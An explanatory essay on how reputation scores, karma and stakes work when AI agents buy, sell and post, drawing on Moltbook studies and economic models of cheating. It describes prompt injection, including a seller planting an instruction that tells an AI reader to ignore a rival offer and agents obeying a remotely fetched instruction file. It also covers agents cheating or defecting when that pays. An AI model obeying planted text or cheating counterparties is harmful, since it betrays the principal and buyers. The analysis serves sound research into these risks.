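# Reputation, karma and incentive design when the participants are AI agents

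## What does a reputation system do, and what changes when its users are AI agents?

A reputation system collects reports about how participants in a market or online community have behaved and publishes a summary, usually a number, that others use to decide whom to deal with. Examples include sellers' star ratings on a shopping site and users' karma points on Reddit. People designed these systems for human users, but AI agents now use them too. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts over many steps, for example by posting, buying or selling, usually for someone else, whom economists call the principal.

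Suppose a principal asks her agent to buy a replacement laptop battery, and two sellers offer one at the same price. The agent has never dealt with either seller, cannot inspect the batteries before buying, and finds the two product descriptions equally convincing. The only difference it can see is in the sellers' reputation scores, which are public summaries of each account's past conduct. One seller has 4.9 out of 5 and the other has 4.3. The agent will probably pick the seller with 4.9. Whether that choice serves the principal depends on who supplied the ratings and whether either seller had a reason to care about them.

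### Hidden quality and hidden effort

A seller may know that its warehouse is full of bad batteries when buyers do not. In markets like this, poor goods tend to drive out good ones, which economists call adverse selection. George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"* showed how far this can go. Suppose half the used cars for sale are sound and half are lemons, meaning cars with hidden faults. Owners would sell a sound car for $1,000 and a lemon for $500, while buyers would pay $1,200 and $600. Every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner, so all of them should sell. But buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $900, and owners of sound cars won't sell at that price. Buyers realize this and offer at most $600, so only lemons sell.

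The agent can also get a bad deal when both warehouses hold good batteries. Once paid, a seller can ship late, pack carelessly or ignore a complaint, because care takes effort and the buyer cannot watch. This is moral hazard, in which one party bears the consequences of another's effort but cannot observe that effort.

Both problems also arise when the sellers are AI agents. An agent that sells research summaries may run on a weak model (hidden quality), or it may skip checking its sources to save on computing costs (hidden effort). The distinction between them is less firm than it is for human sellers, because an owner can replace the model behind an account overnight. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* discusses a post in which an agent called Pith describes its move to a different model, Kimi. Ratings from before such a move reflect the quality of a model the seller no longer uses.

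When quality is hidden, a score helps by informing buyers. If ratings are accurate and a seller's quality doesn't change, buyers can avoid bad sellers whether or not those sellers care about their scores. When effort is hidden, the score works as a threat. The seller takes care now because a bad rating would reduce its later sales. This works only if the seller expects to still be trading under the same name, and if those later sales are worth more to it than what it would save by being careless now. Many of the distinctive features of AI agents weaken this threat.

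Economists would call the whole arrangement a mechanism, meaning a rule that turns participants' actions or reports into rankings, payments or penalties. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honesty is each participant's most profitable choice. One example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A participant's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, so they can't gain by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them. A shop that gives customers a voucher for every five-star review also runs a mechanism, but it isn't incentive compatible, because a disappointed customer has to lie to get the voucher.

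### Business, visibility and engagement

When AI agents receive scores, future business is only one of the rewards, and it is easy to confuse with two others.

A seller's reputation score brings in money for whoever owns the seller. Karma, a reputation score made of the votes on an account's posts and comments, brings visibility. Posts that attract votes rise in the feed, so more participants see them and the account becomes better known. This need not earn anyone money. A human may enjoy the attention, but an agent will pursue karma only if its model or its instructions incline it to. Some agents write as though they are pursuing it. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted the titles of about 106,000 posts by AI agents into 150 topics, and labelled one of them "Agents Observing Sentience to Seek Karma Reinforcement". The blog Astral Codex Ten mentions a post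 about what the top ten posts have in common, a kind of post familiar from human social media.

Engagement is the total number of votes, comments and other reactions a post attracts. It matters here mainly because a developer may optimise for it, by training a model on the posts that drew the most reactions or by keeping whichever version of a prompt drew more. The incentive then acts on the developer, and the agent changes without choosing to.

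None of the three measures truth or usefulness. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) quotes one agent's widely shared complaint that its platform rewards "reaction over truth, utility, or reliability". The post drew 728 upvotes and 4,440 comments.

### Where agents meet scores

That platform was Moltbook, the source of much of the field evidence. It is a social site modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, while humans watch. According to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built it with his own agent as a place for bots to spend their spare time, and launched it in late January 2026. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program on the owner's computer that can read files and send messages. Agents post, comment and vote in topical communities called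 submolts. Popular subjects include consciousness, coding tips and an invented lobster-themed religion.

An agent joins Moltbook when its owner sends it a link to the site's instruction file, which visiting agents load and follow. Agents earn karma from other agents' votes, and the home page has a leaderboard based on karma. According to *skill_book.md*, a copy of the instruction file, the main feed can be sorted by hot, new, top or rising, and the comments with the most upvotes appear first by default.

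Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced in March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its two founders, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The site has kept running since. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, counted 3.25 million posts up to the end of July, and De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted over 4 million in a revision of early October, which implies some ten thousand new posts a day. The site reported more than 2.8 million registered agents by mid-February, but De Marzo and colleagues found only about 185,000 that were ever active. About three quarters of the 183,565 accounts in the data of Di Ciocco and colleagues wrote posts but no comments, so they never answered anyone.

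Moltbook has karma but little commerce. For commerce, developers have created ERC-8004, a standard for public blockchain registries of agents' identities and feedback about them, and x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for online services automatically, usually in very small sums. Researchers have also built simulated marketplaces in which AI buyers and sellers trade fictional goods. The experimenter knows the ground truth (the facts a rating or claim should match, such as a product's real quality) and can therefore check whether a high score went to an honest seller, which is usually impossible on a live platform.

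### How AI participants differ from human ones

Human reputation systems rely on each person having one body and limited hours, remembering being cheated, and disliking punishment. Nobody had to design these traits, and most of them do not hold for AI agents.

**Accounts are very easy to create.** In the first week of February 2026, Moltbook listed more than 1.6 million agents. Huamani reported that researchers at the security firm Wiz inspected its database and found about 17,000 human owners, an average of more than ninety agents each. But one of those researchers, Gal Nagli, said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If the total includes them, the other owners averaged about thirty-five, still far more than people usually hold on a forum.

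Two old tricks become easier when accounts are easy to create. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many accounts that pose as independent participants. For example, a battery seller might open fifty buyer accounts and give himself fifty five-star ratings. In an identity reset, which economists call whitewashing, a participant drops an account with a bad record and starts again under a new one. A seller with a two-star rating might close his shop and reopen it the next day under another name.

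As a defence, Moltbook limits accounts less than a day old to one post every two hours, and older accounts to one every thirty minutes. This does little against someone with many accounts, since a thousand accounts more than a day old can together post 48,000 times a day. A new post can also trigger a puzzle, an arithmetic problem about lobsters in scrambled spelling, which the agent must solve before the post appears. The puzzle keeps out simple scripts and impatient humans, but a language model can solve it as often as its owner likes, so it doesn't show that two accounts have different owners. The site also asks owners to confirm their agents by email and with a public post on X. This is harder to get past, though Chen and colleagues describe the link to a human operator as optional.

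**Agents can also write text with almost no effort.** A detailed review takes a person a quarter of an hour to write, so readers reasonably treat the effort as a small sign of sincerity. A model can write the same review in seconds. On 9 February 2026 agents made 57,113 posts on Moltbook, and the platform later deleted 89% of them. Chen and colleagues compared a copy of the site from that day with one made a week later and found that most of the posts removed that month were attempts to create cryptocurrency tokens. Such crude spam is easy to spot by keyword, but fluent and specific false praise would be much harder to find and takes about as little effort to write.

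**Many agents share one underlying model.** Astral Codex Ten judged that most of the agents on Moltbook in its first days were versions of the same AI, Anthropic's Claude. This matters because an average of many ratings is reliable only if the raters make different mistakes. If each rating has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n ratings is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). When the raters are independent, ρ is zero and this variance approaches zero as n grows. When ρ is 0.2, it never falls below σ²/5, so a thousand ratings are about as informative as five independent ones.

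Nobody has measured ρ for the ratings on Moltbook, but there are signs that it would be well above zero. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, cite earlier work in which the outputs of different language models resembled one another far more than the outputs of different people did. In their own data on about 30,000 regularly active Moltbook agents, the agents' writing grew slightly more alike over the weeks, although a minority stayed distinctive, helped by owners who kept giving them unusual material. Agents that write alike may still rate a seller differently. To correct for shared models, a platform would also have to know which accounts share one, and as Di Ciocco and colleagues note, outside observers generally don't know an agent's model, prompt or memory.

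**Agents may obey text they read.** A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it sometimes treats the material as instructions. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants an instruction in material that an agent will read. In the battery example, a seller could try this by adding a line to the product description that tells any AI reader to ignore the competing offer.

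The platform itself relies on this obedience. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that the instruction file tells agents to fetch a page from the site every four hours or more and follow its instructions, so the owner, or an intruder who gains control of the page, can control what the agents do next. The copy of the instruction file also ranks upvoting as a high-priority action, with the note that "it's free, fast, and builds community". Upvotes from agents that have read this may reflect the instruction rather than a judgement of the post.

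**Agents may keep no memory between sessions.** Astral Codex Ten describes one of the most upvoted early posts on Moltbook, in which an agent complained in Chinese about forgetting and admitted that it had registered a duplicate account after losing track of the first. The agent had reset its identity without any bad intent. An agent that forgets its past purchases can't check a public score against its own experience, so it depends on the score more than a returning human customer would. An agent that sells learns nothing from a bad rating unless a person or program records the lesson where the agent will read it next time. Many owners supply such records, but the threat of lost business then influences the agent only as well as the owner's record-keeping works.

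**Punishment may never reach the person behind the agent.** A human trader who loses an account with ten years of good ratings loses income. An agent has no savings and nothing to fear from a ban, so a penalty deters only if it reaches the person who set the agent up. Moltbook's original terms made agents responsible for what they posted. DigitalToday reported that the site reversed this days after its sale to Meta and made the human users responsible. The new terms cover omissions as well as actions, according to AINews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. In an internal post quoted by TechRound, Meta executive Vishal Shah described the site as a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners".

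The terms mean little unless the platform can reliably link agents to their owners. In February, Nagli told Huamani that there was no way to verify whether a given post had been written by an agent or by a person posing as one. Even when the platform does trace an owner, that person may have had little to do with the offence. In one harmless case, an owner told readers of an Astral Codex Ten essay that his agent had founded the lobster religion's submolt while he slept.

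## When does a good reputation make honesty pay?

Suppose punishment does reach an agent's owner, because an agent that cheats loses customers and the owner loses the income. This loss can deter larger thefts when the customers stay away longer and when the owner values future income more.

### The basic condition

Suppose a battery seller earns h in each period it trades honestly. It can instead cheat, for example by taking payment for its open orders and shipping nothing, which brings in D. Buyers then avoid it for n periods, during which it earns nothing, and afterwards it earns h per period again. Money that arrives one period later is worth d times as much to the seller, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1.

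Honest trade for ever is worth

h + dh + d²h + … = h/(1 − d).

A seller that cheats once gets D now, nothing for the next n periods, and h in every period after that, which is worth

D + d^(n+1) × h/(1 − d).

Honesty pays if cheating is worth no more than honest trade. Rearranging gives

D ≤ h(1 − d^(n+1))/(1 − d).

The right-hand side is the income the cheat gives up in the period when it cheats and in the n periods when buyers stay away. With h = 10 and d = 0.9, the limit is 100 if customers never return, about 69 if they stay away for ten periods, and 19 if they stay away for one. If they come back at once, the limit is 10, so any theft that brings in more than a normal period's earnings is worthwhile. The limit is the same for a seller that plans to cheat again whenever its customers return, because it faces the same choice each time.

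The discount factor d reflects both the seller's impatience and the chance that the seller will not be trading next period. If the owner has a 50% chance of shutting the agent down each period, d is at most 0.5, and even a permanent loss of customers deters only thefts of up to 20. Someone trying out an agent for a week would lose little if its customers left.

The calculation also assumes that buyers always find out about cheating. If they find out with probability p and then stay away for good, the limit becomes h[1 + p × d/(1 − d)]. With p = 0.1 this is again 19, so a permanent ban when buyers detect one cheat in ten deters no more than a one-period ban when they detect every cheat.

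### What free new names cost

An owner can shorten n by resetting the agent's identity. If buyers treat newcomers as well as they treat sellers with clean records, n is zero and the threat disappears. To restore it, buyers have to treat all newcomers worse, including those who have never cheated. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates the resulting loss and proves that no other convention does much better.

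The model has a large population of players. Each period, a fraction α of them leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

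When names are fixed, players can sustain full cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous period. This fails when new names are free, because a player can defect, gain 1, and return in the next period as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. Players could instead threaten to defect forever after anyone's first defection. In theory this sustains cooperation, but a single vandal or mistyped move would end all of it.

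The convention that survives is one that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Veterans sometimes defect against newcomers, who must cooperate anyway. A defector gains 1, so veterans must do this often enough that its expected loss from returning as a newcomer is at least 1. The defector is still in the game next period with probability 1 − α. If dues apply in that period, it loses 2 when it meets a veteran and 1 when it meets another newcomer, compared with what it would have earned under its old name. As a share α of the players are newcomers, the average loss is 2 − α. Veterans must therefore collect dues with a probability of at least 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)], which is about 58% when a tenth of the players leave each period.

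Each time a veteran collects, the pair earns a total of 1 instead of 2. The average payoff per period falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), a loss of about 5% when α is 0.1 and 14% when it is 0.25. The loss therefore grows with turnover, which may be high among agents that owners can create and abandon in minutes.

The proof that nothing does much better applies to large populations in which players occasionally make mistakes. It first shows that veterans must on average be better off than newcomers by some margin, or players would cheat and return as newcomers. It then shows that the least wasteful way to create that margin is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans. Limiting newcomers to small trades at first wastes more, because nobody gains what the newcomers lose. Friedman and Resnick saw dues for newcomers in real markets. New sellers on eBay might have to accept lower prices, and when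 people traded cards for the game *Magic*, the trader without a reputation had to send his card first.

One remedy they discuss is an entry fee for every name. The fee makes a reset expensive without requiring anyone to mistreat newcomers, but the same fee hurts some people more than others. In their example, poor players feel a fee in full, while money matters only a hundredth as much to the rich. When α is 0.1, players stay for ten periods on average, so a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10. A fee that stops the rich from cheating and re-entering has to be at least 111, and no poor player will pay 111 to gain 10. A registry of AI agents would have the same difficulty if it served both hobbyists with a single agent and fraudsters who treat fees as a business expense.

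Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that an intermediary issues only once to each person in a given market. People may still use replaceable names, but everyone distrusts those names, so honest participants choose the identifier they cannot replace. The person's real name can stay secret if the intermediary uses a cryptographic method called a blind signature. It checks who is asking, then signs the new identifier without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. In their model, this restores almost full cooperation and excludes nobody. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the owner, because an owner could get around a limit of one per agent by creating more agents. Even then, an owner could obtain several identifiers by borrowing other people's identities.

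### What reputation has been worth to human sellers

Honesty pays in this way only if a good reputation brings in extra income. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured that extra income in an experiment. Co-author John Swanson sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a net feedback score of more than 2,000. He made matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names. Over 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay the established name 8.1% more. Some of this difference may reflect returning customers rather than the public score, since earlier customers who had left him feedback made up a larger share of the bidding under his usual name than under the new ones.

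On a lot at the median price of $14.99, the premium is about $1.20. A dealer who kept such a lot after receiving payment could sell it again for roughly $15. If buyers then treated him as a newcomer, he would have to sell about thirteen lots at the lower price before the lost premiums exceeded his gain from the theft. That is a reasonable deterrent against stealing one lot, but a much weaker one against cheating fifty buyers in the same week and then leaving.

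In a smaller experiment in the same study, Resnick and colleagues gave some of the new sellers one or two negative ratings. Over 35 pairs of lots, the bad ratings had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. At the time, eBay's listings showed only positive ratings minus negative ones, and the researchers suspect that most buyers never clicked through to the details and so didn't notice the bad ratings.

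Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found a penalty. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. The basic condition predicts this behavior once a seller has decided to quit and d is close to zero, but a seller whose business was failing for other reasons might show the same pattern. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) added that sellers who left may have come back under new names.

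### Why a better reputation can make cheating more tempting

In the basic condition, D is a fixed sum. But customers entrust more business to a seller with a better reputation, so that seller can also steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this effect. Its main application is the trade between AI agents that ERC-8004 and x402 make possible, where anyone can register a new identity cheaply, but the mathematics applies to any seller.

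A seller's reputation in the model has two parts, both between 0 and 1. The score F measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity M measures how much recent trading those ratings are based on. They determine v(F, M), the volume of business that customers entrust to the seller in a period. Volume rises with both and is zero if either is zero. Gatta and colleagues use v = √(F × M) in their numerical work, so a seller with a score of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 handles a volume of 0.3. If its maturity rises to 0.9 and its score stays the same, its volume rises to 0.9.

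An honest seller earns a fee f on each unit of volume and chooses how much effort q to make, at a cost c(q). The platform may also require a stake of κS per unit of volume. This money could have earned something elsewhere, and a is the return lost on each unit staked (the simplest of the cost functions they consider). The honest seller's payoff for the period is

f × v − a × κS × v − c(q).

A seller that cheats takes a share θ of the volume, forfeits its stake, and pays a fixed cost κR to get back into business:

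(θ − κS) × v − κR.

After honest trade, F moves a fraction λ of the way towards the rating that the seller's effort deserved, and M moves a fraction ρ of the way towards a level set by the seller's current activity. After cheating, the seller either keeps its identity, in which case a bad rating lowers F but the long record stays, or has to start again under a new identity, with both F and M close to zero.

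Cheating can reduce a seller's volume far more if the seller has to restart than if it keeps its account. Suppose F and M are both 0.9, and λ and ρ are both 0.05. If the seller cheats, gets the worst possible rating and keeps its account, its score falls to 0.855 and its volume drops from 0.90 to about 0.88. If it has to restart with F and M at 0.01, its volume drops to 0.01. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for given expectations about future earnings, cheating is at least as attractive when more of the seller's reputation survives it. When they solved the whole model by computer, cheating generally paid at fewer reputation levels if cheaters were forced to restart.

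A restart hurts in this model only because new accounts get almost no business. Friedman and Resnick, for whom new names are the problem, showed that this distrust of newcomers is necessary, so the two results are compatible. A real cheat can also choose whether to restart, and can keep an old account that still attracts buyers if that suits it better.

Now suppose there is no stake, with θ = 0.8, f = 0.1 and κR = 0.1. Ignoring the cost of effort, a small seller with a volume of 0.1 earns 0.01 per period by trading honestly and would lose 0.02 by cheating, because the cost of getting back into business exceeds what it could take. At a volume of 1, the same seller earns 0.1 honestly and 0.7 by cheating. Its record may be spotless until then, so buyers who rely on the score will trust it most when it can gain the most by cheating.

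A larger volume also brings larger future fees, which give the seller a reason to stay honest. A thief gains θ once from an extra unit of volume, while an honest seller earns f from it in every period, or f/(1 − β) in total, where β is the discount factor (the d of the basic condition). If reputations change very slowly and there is no stake, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when θ is greater than f/(1 − β), and shrinks with it when θ is smaller. This is the basic condition for a permanent loss, applied to each unit of volume. With θ = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the best-rated sellers have the strongest reason to steal when β is below 0.875.

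### How large a stake would stop it?

A platform can reduce the gain from cheating by requiring a stake. To find out how much it needs, Gatta and colleagues first compare the payoffs from a single period. Leaving out the cost of effort, cheating pays at least as well as honest trade if

(θ − κS) × v − κR ≥ f × v − a × κS × v,

which is the same as

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)] × v ≥ κR.

If the bracket is positive, the left-hand side is largest for a seller with a perfect score and a full record, whose volume is v(1, 1). A stake that deters this seller deters all the others too. Setting the two sides equal at v(1, 1) and solving for the stake gives the threshold

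κS = [θ − f − κR/v(1, 1)]/(1 − a).

With θ = 0.8, f = 0.1, κR = 0.1, v(1, 1) = 1 and a = 0.05, the seller would have to deposit 0.6/0.95, or about 63%, of the business that customers entrust to it.

This benchmark ignores future earnings. If a seller can expect to earn more after honest trade than after cheating, a smaller stake is enough. Gatta and colleagues derive an exact formula for the limiting case in which honest trade leaves a reputation unchanged and a new account never grows. If a new account handles a volume of 0.01 and the other numbers stay as above, the formula gives these stakes:

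| Discount factor β | Smallest stake that deters every seller |
|---|---|
| 0 (only this period counts) | 63% of volume |
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 0.85 | 6% |
| 0.9 | none |

A seller that expects to stay in business needs almost no stake, while one that may disappear next week needs nearly the full 63%. However, the table shows reputation at its most effective, because in this limiting case a seller that cheats never recovers its business. If cheats could rebuild quickly, for example by buying favourable feedback for a few cents, the required stake would rise back towards 63% at every value of β.

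The computer solutions cover cases in which reputations change. Raising the stake or the discount factor generally narrowed the range of reputations at which cheating paid. In one set of runs, reputations changed very slowly, β was 0.9 and the stake ranged from zero to 30% of volume. Without a stake, only sellers with strong reputations cheated, and a large enough stake eliminated the cheating. The exact formula closely matched the computer solutions in these runs, but it became less accurate as reputations changed faster, and temptation no longer always rose with reputation. Gatta and colleagues chose all these parameter values for illustration, and nobody has yet estimated θ or κR for a real market of AI agents.

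### What a stake costs honest sellers

In the worked example, a stake of 63% costs an honest seller about 0.03 per period in lost returns, nearly a third of its fee of 0.1. The platform can reduce this loss by paying interest on the stake or by accepting assets that have few other uses.

For very patient sellers, holding a stake can cost more than forfeiting it. A seller forfeits each unit of stake only once but pays the holding cost a in every period, for a total of a/(1 − β). If a is greater than 1 − β, raising the stake makes cheating relatively more attractive to high-volume sellers. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the limiting case, this does not turn any honest seller into a cheat as long as a is smaller than the fee f. They did not analyse stakes so large that holding them costs more than the fee brings in.

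Stakes can also make the service worse. A seller works hard in this model because better ratings bring more business, and a stake makes that extra business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for sellers that never steal, raising the stake never increases effort and may reduce it. A seller that skips checks to save money keeps its stake, since only theft triggers its loss. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

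Somebody also has to establish that a theft took place. Friedman and Resnick mentioned bonds, which work like stakes, but saw an advantage in plain entry fees because these need no central authority to judge misconduct. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, every theft costs the thief its stake. If only 80% of thefts led to that loss, the one-period threshold in the worked example would rise from 63% to 80% of volume. At 50%, it would be 133%, so sellers would have to deposit more than customers had entrusted to them. Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has the goods, partly avoids this problem by reducing θ, the share that a seller can take.

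### Do language-model agents behave like the seller in the theory?

The seller in these models knows every number in the formula, foresees the consequences of each choice and always takes the most profitable course. If the owner decides when the agent should cheat, the theory only has to describe the owner, and people who run fraud as a business may behave much like the seller in the models. It is less clear that the theory describes an agent that decides for itself when to cheat.

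Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this in a game where one player can give up c so that another gains a larger amount b. Players alternate between giving and receiving, and no pair meets twice, so only strangers who have heard of a giver's generosity can reward it. A giver loses c now and can gain b one round later, so giving is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least c/b and other players learn of it. If they do not, a selfish player should never give. When the agents had no way to gossip, the chat models DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and LLaMA 4 Maverick gave nothing, as predicted, but GPT-4o Mini gave 36% of the time. Models built for reasoning followed the incentives more closely, cooperating when reputation could reward them and holding back when it could not.

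Different companies' models can also respond to the same incentive in opposite ways. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments of a repeated game that varied the chance of a match ending after each round. A 10% chance corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9 and a 25% chance to 0.75, so theory predicts less cooperation as the chance rises. Google's Gemini fit this prediction. After being exploited, it returned to cooperation 3.4% of the time when the ending chance was 10% and 1.7% of the time when it was 25%. At 75%, it always defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving as the chance rose from 10% to 25%.

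A reputation system depends on participants using the record of past conduct, but a longer record can make language-model agents less willing to cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports this effect in experiments with four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, that varied how much history seven models could see, from none to 80 rounds. The effect appeared even though the instructions asked the agents to maximise their long-term reward and told them that another round was very likely, for example with a probability of 99%.

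Newer models have since replaced many of those in these experiments. If the pattern Zhu and colleagues found continues, stronger reasoning will make agents behave more like the seller in the theory. Scores and stakes would then work more predictably, but fewer agents would stay honest when cheating pays.

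## Do AI agents respond to karma and upvotes?

In those games, the researchers told each agent what its choices would earn. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) reports that an upvote on Moltbook adds one point to the author's karma and a downvote subtracts one. Agents can't exchange these points for anything, and a vote doesn't alter the model that wrote the post. Unless a developer trains the model on votes, karma can change an agent only through text that the agent reads later.

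To respond to karma directly, an agent must check how its posts did, have some reason to seek more votes, and keep a note that it will read next time. OpenClaw agents can keep such notes because they start each session by reading their logs from that day and the day before. Karma could also affect an agent through its owner, who may watch the score and rewrite the agent's instructions. Two large studies of Moltbook reach opposite conclusions about whether votes change what agents do.

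### After an agent's most upvoted post

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that agents respond strongly to votes. They merged ten public datasets covering 27 January to 28 February 2026, with 148,335 agents and just over a million posts. For each agent with positive karma and at least one upvoted post, they found the highest-scoring post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. They treated a share above one half as a sign that the reward had made the agent more active.

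Feng and colleagues then sorted about 45,000 agents by karma. The share averaged about 60% among the agents with the most karma and fell steadily to about 35% at the midpoint of the list, where agents had 5 karma. Below that, most agents had posted too little to give a stable average. The researchers conclude that social rewards increase posting, most clearly among high-karma agents.

By the same measure, agents near the midpoint became less active after their best post, which would be an odd effect for a reward. A simpler explanation is that the share depends on how many posts an agent wrote. If votes have no effect and each of an agent's N posts is equally likely to be its best, the expected share of posts that come after the best one is (N − 1)/(2N). This is 33% for an agent with three posts and 48% for one with twenty, and it never reaches 50%. A share of 35% is therefore about what chance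 would produce for agents with three or four posts. Agents that post more also have more chances to collect karma, so the share would rise with karma even if votes had no effect.

Chance of this kind cannot explain the 60% at the top. For those agents, the best post tends to come early. The reward may have led them to post more, but early posts may also have had less competition for attention. An agent that posted at a constant rate and had its best post on 8 February would have about 60% of its posts after the peak. The problem is that Feng and colleagues chose the event by its outcome, searching each agent's whole history for its best post. Whatever made posts do well at a particular time therefore also affected where the "before" period ended.

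The second test concerns what agents write. Feng and colleagues studied 9,214 agents that had at least three posts, at least one upvote and a profile description (their "persona") of at least 50 characters. They used a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and measured how similar each agent's posts were to its persona. Average similarity fell from 0.345 before the agent's best post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of the agents showed a decline.

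Agents' similarity to their personas also falls when votes are left out of the analysis. In another part of the study, Feng and colleagues followed agents that stayed active for at least a week. The average similarity of everything they had written so far fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. An agent's first posts may resemble its persona simply because newcomers introduce themselves. If so, a before-and-after comparison would show a difference whatever point was chosen to divide the posts.

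Token minting is a bigger problem. Minting posts are short pieces of code that claim units of a cryptocurrency, and they made up 57.2% of all the posts in the data. Feng and colleagues date 356,389 of them to 9 February, 96% of that day's posts. (*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), using a different dataset, reports a smaller and later surge of 148,897 posts a day on 11–12 February.) Code will rarely resemble a persona. Suppose an agent's ordinary posts have a similarity of 0.345 to its persona and minting posts have 0.05. If the agent keeps writing the same ordinary posts but 30% of its later posts are minting posts, its average falls to 0.256, the figure that Feng and colleagues found. The 0.05 is only illustrative, but the example shows that minting alone could produce the whole decline.

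Feng and colleagues identified minting posts automatically when they studied the norms of different submolts, but they do not mention excluding these posts from their two tests of reward. Nor do they mention comparing the results with those from a randomly chosen post as the event. They report that the drift was more common among agents whose best posts scored higher, but those agents may differ in other ways, such as how long they had been active. The tests therefore do not show that votes caused either change.

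### Comparing rewarded posts with unrewarded ones

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used a better design. They divided each agent's history into successive windows of ten posts and calculated the average embeddings of the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts in each window. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the high-scoring average and away from the low-scoring one.

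Their measure, net progress, is the increase in distance from the unsuccessful posts minus the increase in distance from the successful ones. Suppose an agent's popular posts were about memory and its unpopular ones were about software bugs. If it then writes more about memory and less about bugs, net progress is positive. If it takes up token minting, it moves away from both groups, and the two changes roughly cancel out. General drift and the minting craze therefore distort this measure much less than they distort the tests by Feng and colleagues.

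As a baseline, Li, Li and Zhou randomly shuffled the scores within each window and repeated the calculation. The real results clustered around zero and overlapped almost completely with the shuffled ones. The same happened when they compared the posts' wording instead of their meaning. On average, agents did not move towards what had earned them votes.

This test could still miss a small effect. More than half of all posts on the site received no upvotes, so many windows must contain several posts with the same score, and the choice of which ones go in the top or bottom group is arbitrary. An agent also needs at least twenty posts to supply two windows, but the average agent in the data of Feng and colleagues wrote seven. The test also covers only what agents write about, so votes might still make them write more.

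Li, Li and Zhou found similar inertia elsewhere. After agents commented on a post, their own posts became no more similar to it than to a random post from the same day. This may not hold on every site. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) reports strong social influence between agents on Chirper.ai, a site resembling X where every user is a language-model agent with a memory. Being influenced by other agents' posts is different from being influenced by a score, but agents that remember their interactions may be more open to both.

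There is also a practical reason to expect little response on Moltbook. Until about 1 March, the checklist that agents followed on each visit had no step for looking at replies to their own posts. Agents could look up their scores, but nothing on the checklist prompted them to.

### What would an agent have to do to earn votes?

To pursue karma, an agent would also need some idea of what earns it. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for patterns in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 27 January to 9 March.

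Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no disapproval on Moltbook. Posts received 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, so about 0.6% of votes were negative, compared with 10–20% on Reddit. All the comments together received 1,084 downvotes. Upvotes were scarce too, with 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments receiving none. The researchers also used an automatic classifier to label content as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The ten accounts that produced the most content with these labels received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Karma on Moltbook rarely falls, so losing it is not much of a threat.

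Votes were also only weakly related to the post features that Zerhoudi and colleagues measured. The correlation with upvotes was 0.063 for word count and 0.018 for the presence of a link, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They conclude that votes carry no signal of quality. This goes further than their evidence, because length and links are poor measures of quality and nobody rated the posts themselves.

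Other results suggest that subject matter does affect votes. In Wieczorek's study of 357 posts about science and research, agents responded better to reflections on AI consciousness and ethics than to purely scientific discussions. Ning Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that posts on topics suggested by the site's instruction file, such as helping one's human, averaged 38.2 upvotes, while all other posts averaged 7.7. Some of that gap may reflect timing, since the "my human" theme was about four times as common in the site's first days as after a shutdown in early February. Still, an agent that followed the suggestions would probably have gained votes without looking at its score.

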